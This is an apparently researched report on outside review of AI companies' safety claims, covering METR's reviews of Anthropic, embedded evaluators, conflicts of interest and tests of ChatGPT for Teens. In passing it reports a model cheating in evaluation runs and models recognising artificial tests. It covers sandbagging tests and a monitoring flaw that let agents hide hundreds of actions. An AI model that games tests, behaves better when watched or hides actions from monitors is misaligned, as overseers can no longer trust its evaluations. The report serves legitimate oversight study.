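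The main disagreement was about tests that a model might recognise as tests. Anthropic had checked Opus 4.6's behaviour largely in invented scenarios. If the model could tell they were artificial, it might have behaved better than it would in real use. METR therefore rated itself "uncertain" about Anthropic's claim that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide bad goals from such an assessment. METR also knew of misconduct that the assessment had missed. For example, METR found 19 runs in its own measurements in which Opus 4.6 cheated, compared with five for Opus 4.5, although it hadn't tested the two models in identical ways.

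Anthropic revised the report within three weeks of first sharing it, and METR then dropped two significant criticisms and six minor ones. One of the two significant criticisms was that Anthropic had treated reinforcement learning (training by reward) as the main source of dangerous goals, although other stages of training might produce them too. METR kept its criticism about artificial tests but agreed with the overall conclusion that the risk was "very low but not negligible".

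In both cases, METR described changes to the text of Anthropic's report rather than to the model. Opus 4.6 was already public, so neither review could have affected the decision to launch it. METR did recommend that Anthropic change its safeguards by monitoring close to 100 percent of its internal use of Claude Code, the company's programming tool, instead of 10 percent.

### Who controls what the public reads

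Anthropic could have vetoed publication of either review but didn't. The only redaction was one minor point, which METR rephrased to reveal less about the model's training. Anthropic had also let METR say publicly that the reviews were under way, so people would have noticed if one had never appeared. The policy now promises that external reviewers may publish anything, including criticism of how Anthropic treated them, except confidential information.

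OpenAI kept similar control over a test of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. It gave METR the finished model, a version without the usual restrictions, and access to the model's raw reasoning, but METR (2026) disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's post about the results. Lawyers may need to remove trade secrets, but a communications team has an interest in how the company looks.

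METR has also chosen its own question instead of responding to a company's report. This avoids a weakness of ordinary reviews, in which the company decides beforehand which threats to discuss. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) is a pilot assessment of the danger that AI agents inside a developer start operating without the developer's permission. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. METR states that, unless it notes otherwise, no company's redactions removed information important to its conclusions.

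Reviewers also need to watch for changes to the thresholds. In May 2026, Anthropic revised its threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the threshold used to cover AI that could "significantly help" people who might make such weapons, and it now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. In its August risk report, Anthropic acknowledged that its models may significantly help potential weapon makers but concluded that the models don't meet the new threshold.

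Anthropic says the new wording tracks the threat better, and it may be right, since the old wording could cover a model that saved experts a few weeks of reading. But a reviewer who checks a model only against the current threshold would not learn that it might have crossed the previous one. Weapons specialists could have told readers whether the change was justified. By the time of the August report, the Trust had not used its power to request an external review. thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, argued that it should request one for at least the next report.

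### Review by obligation

The reviews so far depended on an invitation from the company. A company can stop inviting a reviewer whose conclusions it dislikes, so some governments have made parts of the process compulsory.

Stelling and colleagues describe two laws that already refer to safety frameworks. The EU AI Act imposes duties on developers of general-purpose AI that poses "systemic" risks, and a developer can show that it complies by signing a code of practice. Signatories must give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets set criteria. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish their frameworks. A company that violates its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation.

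Fines encourage companies to keep their promises but also to make weaker ones, such as "we may consider pausing" instead of "we will pause development", because a weak promise is hard to break. According to Stelling and colleagues, it is legally unclear what would count as a violation in California. The EU's approach is less exposed to this problem because the code rather than the company sets the criteria for a framework.

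An Illinois law adds annual audits from 2028. Their usefulness will depend on what auditors have to examine. Anthropic, for example, has promised to commission a review about once a year to check whether it followed the main procedures in its own policy, but the review won't assess whether the company's conclusions were right. A developer could publish each risk report on time and pass such an audit even if its most important claim was based on a survey of 16 people.

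Compulsory review solves a different problem from the one METR worked on. It can guarantee that someone checks a company's risk claims, even when the company doesn't want them to. The reviewer's chance of finding an error, such as a miscounted answer, depends on their expertise and on how many of the company's private documents they can read.

### Evaluators inside the companies

A visiting reviewer mostly sees what the company decides to send, while an embedded evaluator works inside the company and can look for evidence directly. OpenAI tried a limited version of embedded evaluation in the summer of 2026. METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, each sent one researcher to examine the system that monitors OpenAI's AI agents. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the two had access to internal code, documents and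 some technical staff between 21 July and 11 August. They were accompanied by staff on site and used OpenAI devices that never left the building.

The outside evaluators found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitoring system. OpenAI says it has fixed all the weaknesses that affected its working safeguards, but the evaluators haven't verified this. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary from which OpenAI could redact sensitive information. The evaluators had no right to disclose any redacted information on their own.

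In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators in AI companies, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would also give them employee-level access. Anthropic first named the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator, and Accenture's AI business, Faculty, would lead the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group and that Anthropic will pay for the evaluation. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that nobody who has other significant business with a lab should evaluate it.

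On 15 October, Anthropic announced much broader access for six METR employees. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that they have company laptops, office space and internal tools similar to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can publish assessments of the company's risks, incidents and safety practices without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can ask them to remove only certain kinds of information, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of a model's design. METR may say what kind of information it removed and whether it agreed with the removal.

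This fixes some of the limits of the spring reviews. Anthropic encourages its employees to talk to METR as they would to colleagues, so METR could now ask people about their survey answers instead of reading a summary. But METR is the only evaluator with this much access. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report, describes two lower levels of access. Evaluators at the middle level receive less information but can publish without Anthropic's permission. Those at the lowest level, including the biosafety non-profit SecureBio, do narrow reviews and need permission to publish.

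OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes their terms.

| Evaluator | What it will examine | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One training run, a narrower scope than METR had proposed |
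| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, with no public results on models that only OpenAI uses |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Apollo's terms with OpenAI protect it from some kinds of pressure. OpenAI can ask it to redact confidential information, but cannot ask for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what an OpenAI employee told it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

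thezvi welcomes the agreements and the choice of evaluators but argues that they fall short of Altman's pledge. The evaluators have no access to OpenAI's internal messages on Slack, can speak only to some employees and will leave after a short pilot. None of the four projects checks whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. Mikita Balesni, a former OpenAI safety researcher, recalled watching outside evaluators negotiate over small improvements in access during his last week there, although Altman had already promised them employee-like access.

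OpenAI has reasons to be careful about giving evaluators access. AI companies worry that evaluators could take secrets to competitors, and OpenAI points out that no standard for embedded assessments exists yet. Transluce expects to return for about eight weeks in early 2027 with broader access. Still, access to selected models, documents and employees is less than an employee has, so OpenAI has yet to deliver what Altman promised.

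OpenAI presents the four agreements as part of its commitments under the White House accord, whose signatories (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) promised to use independent external auditors. thezvi thinks the agreements plausibly satisfy the accord, but they cover much less than an ordinary audit. A financial auditor examines a company's accounts as a whole against rules that also apply to other companies, whereas OpenAI's evaluators each use their own methods to examine a few agreed questions.

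Without shared rules for rating faults, METR might call a fault a "significant issue" while another evaluator calls the same fault "minor", and a company could choose the more lenient evaluator. The standards body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were still setting up in October could supply those rules.

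## How much influence do outside experts have, and how independent are they?

Few outsiders get as close to a developer as METR's staff at Anthropic. Most experts advise an AI company for a few hours or weeks, and often only the company knows what it did with their advice. Researchers have asked people in the industry about this, and the answers suggest that outsiders usually get involved late and influence details.

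### What practitioners report

The broadest evidence is *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026), a review of 161 studies of how people in industry deal with the fairness, privacy and safety of AI systems. The studies were published between 2019 and August 2025. Interviews were the main method, used in 106 of them.

Companies increasingly bring in domain experts, especially in regulated fields such as healthcare and finance. For example, clinicians check whether a system is safe and useful for patients. Policy specialists, including some who helped draft the EU AI Act, check whether a company's tools will comply with upcoming rules. Healthcare experts in one study worried that the pressure to launch quickly and make a profit conflicted with medical ethics.

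The same obstacles recur throughout the review. Good experts are expensive and busy, and in two studies, teams that wanted domain experts to help evaluate a model couldn't fit their schedules or afford them. Privacy rules made it hard for developers of healthcare systems to show clinicians internal data, and managers hesitated to let outsiders see unfinished features. More than 120 of the 161 studies mention that companies give responsible AI work lower priority than other AI development.

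Kallina and colleagues surveyed 130 practitioners and found that most outside advice comes late. They also asked who decides which people to involve and how. The most common answers were the development team (44 percent), top executives (35 percent) and the company's lawyers (35 percent). Only 14 percent named someone responsible for ethics. Of the respondents, 23 percent had involved outside domain experts. Only 4 percent had involved the general public, although 28 percent said their system affected the public.

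Seven of the ten practitioners interviewed said outsiders' views might conflict with what managers or colleagues already believed. One described pressure to "try and get the answers that we want". Nearly half said it was hard to get the company to act on what outsiders had told them.

These problems predate the current generation of chatbots. For *Going public*, Groves, Peppin and colleagues (2023) interviewed nine practitioners at AI companies and three outside specialists between September 2022 and January 2023. Interviewees most often described participation as consultation, generally with domain experts rather than members of the public, and usually about a product's design or usability. Participants got no power over decisions. An interviewee at a large company recalled a project in which staff were told to "go back and get a different answer".

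The two reports of pressure for a particular answer each come from one person, so they can't show how common such pressure is. There is stronger evidence that outsiders rarely influence a system's purpose. Only three of the practitioners Kallina and colleagues interviewed had even asked outsiders whether a system's objective was worth pursuing.

### The limits of interviews

Interviews are a good way to learn about obstacles. An employee who says she had no budget for experts knows this directly. She is a weaker source on whether an expert changed a decision, because she may have seen only part of the process. If a psychologist's comment passes through three meetings before it reaches the person who writes the rule, that person may think it was a colleague's idea. The employee who arranged the consultation, meanwhile, may give the psychologist too much credit.

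Even someone who attended every meeting can only guess what the company would have done without the advice, as with OpenAI's adult mode. An experiment could help. For instance, a company could send experts a random half of its draft rules and compare how much each half changed. Deng and colleagues found only two controlled experiments of any kind among the 161 studies.

The people who agree to an interview also differ from those who don't. Groves and colleagues sent 47 personal invitations. Twelve people explicitly declined, and three of those who took part refused to be quoted. Many interviewees already had an interest in public participation, so the interviews probably make such participation look more common than it is. Some interviewees may also have held back examples that would embarrass their employers.

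Most of the evidence comes from companies unlike OpenAI or Anthropic. Deng and colleagues note that most studies concern older kinds of machine learning, and they call for research inside the leading AI laboratories. Those laboratories can afford more experts than a typical software company, but they release models quickly and have more money at stake in each release.

### Evidence of influence

To show that an expert changed a policy, a company would need to publish four things.

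| Evidence | What it establishes | What could be true without it |
|---|---|---|
| A dated draft | What the company planned before it asked | It had already settled on the final rule |
| The advice | What the expert recommended | The expert never suggested the change, or suggested a bigger one |
| The company's reply | Why it accepted or rejected each point | It made the change for another reason, such as a lawsuit |
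| The changed text | What the company did in the end | It thanked the expert and changed nothing |

Suppose a company's draft policy, dated 1 March, tells a model to give a crisis number in every reply to a suicidal user. A psychiatrist objects in writing that people stop reading a message they have seen ten times. The company agrees in writing, and the rule it publishes in April requires the number once, and again if the danger increases. Anyone who reads the draft, the objection, the company's reply and the published rule can see how the psychiatrist's objection changed the rule.

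Suppose the company announces only that it "consulted psychiatrists" on its crisis rule. Readers would learn that the company contacted some experts, but not what they said or what happened next. The announcement would still be true if the company had written the April rule in January and the psychiatrists had merely approved it, or if they had all objected.

Knowing who tested a model reveals little about how much influence they had. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI lists the organisations that tested early versions and final launch candidates of its o3 model, including METR, Apollo Research and the American and British AI safety institutes. OpenAI says it reports testers' findings in its system cards "where possible and relevant", so the company decides what to report. Even a published finding isn't evidence of influence, because a company can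 publish a criticism and still launch the model unchanged.

OpenAI came closer to the full record with gpt-oss, a model whose weights it released to the public. Before the release, OpenAI estimated what an attacker could do with the model by training it to be as dangerous as possible. Outside reviewers spent several weeks examining the method and recommending improvements. OpenAI says it changed the process in response, recorded which recommendations it adopted, and gave its reasons for rejecting the others. A dated copy of the original method would make it easier to check how much the reviewers changed.

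A record like this can still overstate experts' influence. A company that accepts 18 of 20 recommendations can say it followed 90 percent of the advice, even if the 18 concerned wording and either of the other two would have delayed the launch. The record can also understate influence. A drafter who knows that a psychiatrist will read a rule may remove its weakest clause beforehand without documenting the reason.

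Companies have little incentive to publish such records. Some of the practitioners Groves and colleagues interviewed worried about their company's reputation, and one said details of its methods might count as intellectual property. Another doubted that bad publicity mattered much, saying that five years of critical headlines about the industry hadn't affected "share price, or revenue".

### Five threats to independence

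An expert can have a lot of influence because she tells the company what it wants to hear, so readers also need to know how free she was to disagree. Five features of a typical consultation can limit that freedom, even if everyone involved is honest.

A company that chooses its own advisers can get a favourable panel without asking anyone to change their mind. Suppose 30 percent of qualified experts would strongly object to a plan. A panel of eight chosen at random would have a 94 percent chance of including at least one of them. If the company invites people from a circle in which only 5 percent would object, the chance falls to 34 percent. A company can skew its panel this way by accident, because staff tend to invite people they know and have found easy to work with.

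The company usually chooses the question too, and sometimes influences the method. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) asks evaluators who measure its models' capabilities to run at least a baseline test through Codex, the company's own coding agent. This is sensible, because a model can look weaker than it is when a tester connects it to poor tools, but it gives OpenAI some say in how others test its models. The playbook covers the technical quality of evaluations, but not who should choose or pay the evaluators.

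In its November 2025 account of external testing, OpenAI says it offers all its outside assessors compensation, either as money or as help with the cost of using its models, though some decline. Payment never depends on the result, but a tester may still hope for another contract. A small organisation that gets half its income from one developer might have to dismiss staff if it lost that client.

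**Confidentiality.** OpenAI's assessors sign non-disclosure agreements, and the company has published excerpts from its contracts. In one excerpt, confidential information includes the tester's own work, the terms of the agreement, and the output of any model version that OpenAI hasn't released. A tester who finds a fault in an early version that is never released needs OpenAI's permission to describe it. She may also be unable to correct a company summary that understates her findings.

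Other terms are looser. According to another excerpt, most information stops being confidential after two years, although trade secrets stay protected. Researchers can also include results from a model's public version in non-commercial publications without breaching confidentiality.

Testers need a company's permission to examine its models before launch. By default, OpenAI gives them models that are public or ready for release. When it considers this necessary, it provides more access, such as a version that answers even harmful requests. A tester who publishes a harsh report may worry about getting less access next time. That worry can affect what the tester writes even if the company never makes a threat, and outsiders can't easily tell why a tester wasn't invited.

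OpenAI reviews and approves assessors' publications, and says it does so to protect confidential information and ensure factual accuracy. The contract excerpt requires written approval before any publication, but sets no deadline and doesn't limit the grounds for refusal. A company with this power could delay a critical report until after a launch, when it would matter less. OpenAI has approved detailed reports by METR, Apollo Research and the security firm Irregular, so it doesn't block everything. But readers can't tell how many reports it has refused, or how many were never written because testers expected a refusal.

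These excerpts are illustrations from 2025, and some later agreements, such as Apollo's, limit what OpenAI can redact.

### What medicine can teach

Medicine has much better evidence on whether sponsors affect results, because researchers can compare thousands of drug trials by who paid for them. The best-known comparison is a systematic review published by Cochrane, an organisation that summarises medical evidence. *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* reports that the review covered 75 studies, which together compared more than 8,000 trials.

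Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues (2017), in *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, concluded that studies sponsored by a product's manufacturer reach more favourable results and conclusions than studies with other sponsors. The conclusions of industry-sponsored studies also agreed less often with their own results, with a risk ratio of 0.83 (95 percent confidence interval 0.70 to 0.98) based on only six papers. If conclusions matched results in 90 of every 100 independent studies, they would match in about 75 of every 100 sponsored ones. WONCA's *Industry sponsorship influences research outcomes* adds that 19 papers on the size of a treatment's effect differed too much for the reviewers to combine them.

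Later figures show the same pattern. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* covers 409 trials with industry funding. The results favoured the sponsor in 92 percent of those funded only by industry and in 80 percent of those with mixed funding. The odds ratio of 2.9 makes this 12-point gap sound larger than it is, because odds rise steeply near 100 percent. The comparison can't show that funding caused the gap because, for example, companies may be more willing to pay the whole cost of a trial they expect to succeed.

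An expert who advises on an AI policy is more like a doctor who helps write a treatment guideline than a scientist who runs a trial. The evidence linking conflicts of interest to bias is weaker for guidelines than for trials. According to *How to recognize a trustworthy clinical practice guideline*, a 2020 systematic review found a risk ratio of 1.26 for the link between conflicts of interest and favourable recommendations. The confidence interval runs from 0.93 to 1.69, so the data are compatible with a substantial bias or with none. *Conflict of interest disclosure in biomedical research*, another review, nevertheless states that guideline contributors with a conflict are more likely to recommend the treatment.

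The comparison with AI advice fails in several ways, so it would be wrong to apply a figure such as 0.83 to AI. There is no large set of similar AI consultations, some paid for by the developer and some not, from which to estimate a bias. The incentives also differ. A drug company wants its trial to succeed, but an AI company that hires people to attack its safeguards has good reason to want them to find faults before its users do, and the testers can build a reputation by finding them. An expert asked to endorse a finished policy has more reason to be agreeable, so the bias may depend on the task.

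The ways sponsors can influence a study are easier to apply to AI evaluations. Those that Medical Xpress (2017) lists from the Cochrane review range from how researchers frame the question to selective reporting and "spin". Lundh and colleagues also found that the usual checks for flawed studies didn't explain the sponsors' advantage. An AI evaluation could similarly follow all the technical advice in OpenAI's playbook and still answer a question that suits the company.

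### The case for paid experts with confidential access

Developers can reply that unpaid experts have interests too. Medical guideline writers recognise that conflicts of interest can come from professional status and intellectual commitments as well as money. A psychologist who has spent years warning about chatbots would find it awkward to conclude that one is safe. An advocacy group may depend on donors who share its fears. Unpaid work also excludes people who can't afford to do it, and they may include some of the best-qualified critics.

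Two groups of researchers with different ties to industry found that companies involve outsiders in an ad hoc way and with too few resources. Five of the nine people who wrote the review of 161 studies work at Microsoft Research, part of a company that sells AI products. Groves and colleagues worked at the Ada Lovelace Institute, which accepts no money from technology companies. The agreement between the two groups is a better reason to trust the finding than either group's independence would be by itself.

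Developers can also point out that experts with confidential access can learn things that public documents don't show. In one test, Apollo Research led GPT-5.5 to believe that high scores might cause OpenAI to delete some of its abilities or block its release. The model still answered correctly, so someone who saw only the answers would have found almost no sign of deliberate underperformance. Apollo could also read the model's reasoning, and in 52 percent of the samples from this test it found moderate or stronger signs that the model recognised an alignment test, compared with none in the control samples. OpenAI acknowledges that this makes the reassuring result harder to interpret.

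An outsider without a contract could have published whatever she liked about GPT-5.5, but she would have missed this. A confidentiality agreement alone is therefore a poor reason to dismiss a tester's finding. Critical findings from a paid tester deserve particular attention because she had some reason to soften them. It is harder to judge a favourable finding unless readers know what else she was free to say.

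### Remedies

The easiest remedy is for a developer to disclose who chose each expert, what it paid them, what they signed and whether it approved their publications. The OpenAI excerpt makes the agreement's terms confidential, so a tester bound by it can't reveal all of this unless the developer discloses it first or gives permission.

Voluntary disclosure is often incomplete. *How to recognize a trustworthy clinical practice guideline* cites a 2019 review in which 32 percent of guideline authors had undisclosed financial conflicts. In *Underreporting of conflicts of interest in clinical practice guidelines*, Bindslev, Schroll and colleagues (2013) checked 254 authors of 45 Danish guidelines against a public list kept by the country's health authority. They found conflicts for 135 authors, in 43 of the guidelines. A similar public list for people who advise AI companies would let journalists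 and other researchers check what the experts and developers report.

Disclosing a conflict of interest doesn't remove it. *PRISMA 2020 explanation and elaboration*, a guide to reporting systematic reviews, therefore also asks researchers to explain how they managed their conflicts. For example, they might bar reviewers from judging the quality of studies they worked on. An AI developer could similarly ask one group of clinicians to write a rule and another to rate the model's replies against it.

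Fixed terms would reduce evaluators' fear of losing access. If a contract guarantees two years of access, the company can't withdraw it after the first unwelcome report. The fear may return as renewal approaches. Non-renewable terms would solve this, but the company would then lose evaluators just when they knew its systems well.

A third party that selects and pays the experts would deal with two of the threats. Developers could contribute to a common fund, and an independent body would assign experts to each review. The body would need a secure income, or the largest contributor could gain influence by threatening to leave. It would also need the power to obtain the models and documents that the experts have to examine. Deng and colleagues discuss a related proposal for Algorithm Review Boards, modelled on the committees that review research on human subjects. Such boards are still rare,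 and those that exist often lack clear authority and resources.

Medicine also shows that a rule about independence achieves little if nobody enforces it. *Financial Relationships between Organizations That Produce Clinical Practice Guidelines and the Biomedical Industry* reports on 41 organisations whose policies required most members of a guideline committee to be free of conflicts of interest. Twenty-five of them produced a guideline for which most committee members disclosed financial ties to biomedical companies. Enough experts without such ties may be hard to find in a narrow field, and the same could be true of AI safety testing, where many people with the right skills have worked for a developer or want to.

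Giving experts a right to publish dissent would most directly address the problems of confidentiality and company approval. The contract would list what the company may remove, such as customer data or instructions that could help an attacker, and set a deadline for its review. The expert could publish everything else, including the fact that the company had removed something. METR's agreement with Anthropic already works roughly like this. Readers could also look for evidence of the expert's influence by comparing the published advice with the company's final rule. But the right doesn't help if the company invites only people who don't want to dissent.

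The right combination depends on what is at stake. A developer that asks four clinicians about the wording of one reply doesn't need an independent fund to choose them. It can publish its draft, their comments and the terms they agreed to at almost no cost. But when experts judge whether a model is safe enough to release, the company may stand to gain or lose billions of dollars depending on their answer. Someone outside the company should choose those experts, even if this makes the review slower and more expensive.

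## What makes a safety position defensible in public?

A company can consult independent experts and follow their advice, and parents, journalists or officials may still reject its safety position. That position is well supported, rather than merely well presented, if the evidence would persuade a fair-minded person who distrusts the company. Clear writing and a professor's name on the page may persuade only people who already trust it.

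Readers can test a safety claim by asking whether the company could have published the same text if the claim were false. OpenAI could announce alerts for parents in the same words whether the alerts arrive within ten minutes or not at all. An honest table of alert times from a thousand test conversations, including those where the alert never arrived, would look very different in the two cases.

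### What a critic can ask for

Critics can make six requests about any safety position. The table applies them to a rule that a chatbot should alert parents when a teenager seems to be in danger.

| Request | What a good answer would contain |
|---|---|
| The exact rule | Which accounts get alerts, for which dangers and how soon |
| The reasons | Why the company tells parents, although some parents are part of the problem |
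| The evidence | How many test conversations led to an alert, how long it took and how many alerts were false alarms |
| The strongest objection, with an answer | Teenagers who expect an alert may stop asking for help, and what the company does about that |
| Dissent among advisers | How many of them opposed the rule, and why |
| What would change the company's mind | For example, a rate of missed cases at which it would withdraw the feature |

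When OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens in August 2026, the child-safety organisation Common Sense Media published *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* on the same day. In it, Torney and Radesky asked how quickly alerts reach parents, how often the system fails to send them, how many families have linked their accounts, and how well OpenAI detects teenagers who give a false age. OpenAI could answer most of these questions with a number. They also wrote that separate, age-appropriate versions for minors were the right direction, so OpenAI couldn't answer their questions just by defending that goal.

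Critics should also say what would change their minds. In September 2025, when OpenAI first announced plans for a teen version, the children's advocacy group Fairplay (2025) responded that ChatGPT shouldn't target minors "until it is proven safe for them". Unless Fairplay explains what would count as proof, OpenAI can't know which test results would satisfy it. Common Sense Media set a more specific standard, requiring ChatGPT to offer a crisis resource in at least 95 percent of the cases that called for one.

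### When "experts support this" is a good argument

Most people can't judge whether a reply to a suicidal teenager is good, so a company can reasonably point out that experts approve of it. Their approval carries more weight if they are competent on the exact point in dispute and independent enough to disagree with the company. It also carries more weight if other qualified people largely agree with them, and if the company quotes them only on the question it asked them.

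Experts are qualified to judge fewer questions than their job titles suggest. A psychiatrist can say whether a message calls for a crisis hotline, but she has no special knowledge of how often a company's software sends an alert.

Experts' independence matters because their endorsement is informative only if they might have withheld it. Suppose a parent thinks a new safeguard is as likely to work as not. If the company's experts would endorse 90 percent of safeguards that work and 80 percent of those that don't, their endorsement should raise her estimate only from 50 to 53 percent. If they would still endorse 90 percent of those that work but only 20 percent of those that don't, her estimate should rise to 82 percent.

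A company that quotes supporters should also say how many people it asked. If it asked a hundred experts and only five liked the plan, it could still publish five favourable quotations.

Companies can break the last condition unintentionally. For example, an expert who says that parents should know about a child's eating disorder has endorsed a goal, but the company can't use her statement as evidence that its alerts work.

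### What OpenAI promised in August 2026

ChatGPT for Teens is a set of features and restrictions for users aged 13 to 17. According to *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), OpenAI applies it automatically when users give an age in that range or its system estimates that they are under 18. Homework reminders would steer students towards Study Mode, which asks guiding questions instead of just giving answers. Parents with linked accounts would receive alerts related to eating disorders as well as the existing safety alerts. ChatGPT would not use romantic language, encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings.

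OpenAI wrote that its protections for minors drew on "developmental science and guidance from experts", but it didn't name those experts. It quoted two outsiders by name: Racquel Gibson, who teaches maths at a Miami high school, and Karim Meghji, the chief executive of CodeAI, which became OpenAI's partner in the same announcement. Gibson praised the homework reminders, which a maths teacher is well placed to judge, and Meghji explained why students should understand how AI works. Neither commented on suicide, eating disorders or emotional dependence.

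The announcement also cited research showing that students remember more when they test themselves and explain the material. The research supports teaching with guiding questions, but it doesn't show that a tired 15-year-old will choose the questions when ChatGPT also offers the answer.

Three specialists gave their views that month in Engadget's *Child safety experts are skeptical of OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens*. Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media said the commitments were important but needed evidence. When his organisation tested the alerts to parents in November 2025, they took at least 24 hours to arrive, sometimes more than 48, and some never came. OpenAI now aimed to notify parents within an hour, after its own employees had reviewed the conversation.

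Josh Golin, Fairplay's executive director, wanted to know how many chats OpenAI flags each day, how many people review them and how long each review takes. He thought OpenAI should have tried the alerts on a smaller group first to learn whether they are accurate and whether they leave teenagers better off.

Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, a psychologist at Washington University in St. Louis, supported the alerts. She said that one of the most effective treatments for teenagers with eating disorders gives their parents an active role, although she acknowledged that some parents contribute to the problem. She is well qualified to say this, and it is a good argument for telling parents, but it doesn't show that OpenAI's system will tell them in time. She, Torney and Golin all considered it a weakness that the alerts work only if parent and child have linked their accounts.

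### How Common Sense Media tested the product

Common Sense Media had already tested ChatGPT on teen accounts in July and early August, so it could repeat the same prompts after the launch. *ChatGPT for Teens*, which it published in October, covers more than 4,000 prompts, about half from each period. For the mental health test, three child and adolescent psychiatrists judged that 201 of 390 messages called for a crisis resource. They decided this beforehand, so nobody could adjust the standard to suit the replies.

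| Share of replies to the 201 messages that… | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| named a crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| referred the user to a specific kind of professional | 68% | 58% |
| gave any of these or a general medical resource | 77% | 74% |
| encouraged the user to tell a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |
| used urgent language, such as "right now" | 88% | 78% |

The fall from 77 to 74 percent amounts to about six replies and could easily be chance. The drop in replies that gave a hotline number is harder to attribute to chance. It was steepest for depression, where the share fell from 63 to 3 percent, but for drugs and alcohol the share rose from 4 to 58 percent.

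Common Sense Media acknowledges that OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between the two periods, so the comparison can't show that the teen settings caused the decline. The cause matters less to parents than the result, which at 74 percent is well below the 95 percent threshold. The threshold also calls for some caution, because a chatbot that gave a hotline number in every reply would meet it, but teenagers might stop reading the number. ChatGPT already gave crisis resources in 27 of 30 conversations about attention deficit disorder in which the psychiatrists thought none was needed.

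Some of ChatGPT's protections worked. It refused romantic and sexual roleplay, and the clinical reviewers judged much of its crisis advice sound. For example, ChatGPT refused to give a girl with signs of an eating disorder a minimum number of calories and repeatedly urged her to tell her mother and see a doctor.

The alerts performed worst. Testers created more than a dozen new free accounts, linked each to a parent account and posed as teenagers in crisis for anywhere from under five minutes to an hour. No parent account received an alert. In the longer mental health test, a teen account with hundreds of prompts in its history triggered two alerts after the launch, each within an hour of testing on the topic. Common Sense Media concludes that the alerts seem to depend on an account's history rather than on how serious a message is. This is plausible, but the accounts also differed in other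 ways. For instance, the accounts that triggered no alerts were free, while the alerts reproduced in the report came from a paid account.

Other promises failed in simpler ways. With Study Mode off, ChatGPT showed a homework reminder in 91 percent of 80 runs but completed the assignment in all of them. Testers also registered as 19-year-olds and sent about 1,000 prompts over seven days, mentioning middle school and giving their age as 13. OpenAI never moved these accounts to the teen version.

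Common Sense Media rated ChatGPT an "unacceptable risk" for everyone under 18 and urged OpenAI to keep teenagers off it until independent tests show that the safety features work. The rating combines test results with the organisation's own judgement of how bad each harm would be. Common Sense Media did not measure inter-rater agreement, so readers can't tell how consistently its testers and experts scored ChatGPT's replies.

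### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI disputed the findings in a statement quoted in Marketplace's *ChatGPT for Teens' safeguards don't work, risk assessment finds* (2026), arguing that most of the testing may have ended before parental controls were fully active. While reviewing a draft of the report, OpenAI had told Common Sense Media that alerts start working only about three hours after a parent and teenager link their accounts. Some of the test accounts had been linked for less than three hours and others for longer.

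This objection is fair for accounts linked for less than three hours, because a lack of alerts during that time doesn't show how they work once active. Common Sense Media could largely settle this by publishing how long each account had been linked when its conversation began. It stands by its interpretation, and Yeni Şafak's *Study warns ChatGPT for Teens poses 'unacceptable risk' to children* adds that Common Sense Media had checked with OpenAI before testing that the teen features were fully launched. The delay is also a fault for parents, since OpenAI mentioned it on its help pages only after the review.

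The delay can't explain the missing hotline numbers, the finished homework or the 13-year-olds on adult accounts, and OpenAI's statement offers little on these points. OpenAI claims that the tests don't reflect "expert perspectives on how AI can support teens", but it doesn't identify the experts or their views. On the day of the report, it also published data showing that fewer than 2 percent of teenage users spent more than three consecutive hours on ChatGPT, according to Engadget's *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*. That is reassuring about typical use, but it gives parents no information about what happens when a teenager mentions suicide.

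OpenAI announced further protections later in October. According to Punto Informatico's *ChatGPT: OpenAI annuncia nuove protezioni per minori*, they include less information about weapons, more behavioural signals for estimating age and a first Community Safety Report, due in early 2027. Better age estimates would address one of the test's findings, though only another test can show whether the estimates have improved. The protections also include alerts to parents when OpenAI suspends a teenager's account over violence, but these weren't a response to the test report, because Moon (2026) had described them in July in *OpenAI will start notifying parents if their teen has been kicked off*.

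Common Sense Media and OpenAI have often worked together. Common Sense Media announced that they had agreed to collaborate on AI guidelines and a selection of family-friendly chatbots, and OpenAI promotes a course for teachers that it developed with the organisation's education branch. The two also backed a California measure that, according to Common Sense Media, would require independent safety audits and alerts to parents when children show signs of self-harm. OpenAI had therefore publicly accepted much of the standard that its product now seemed not to meet.

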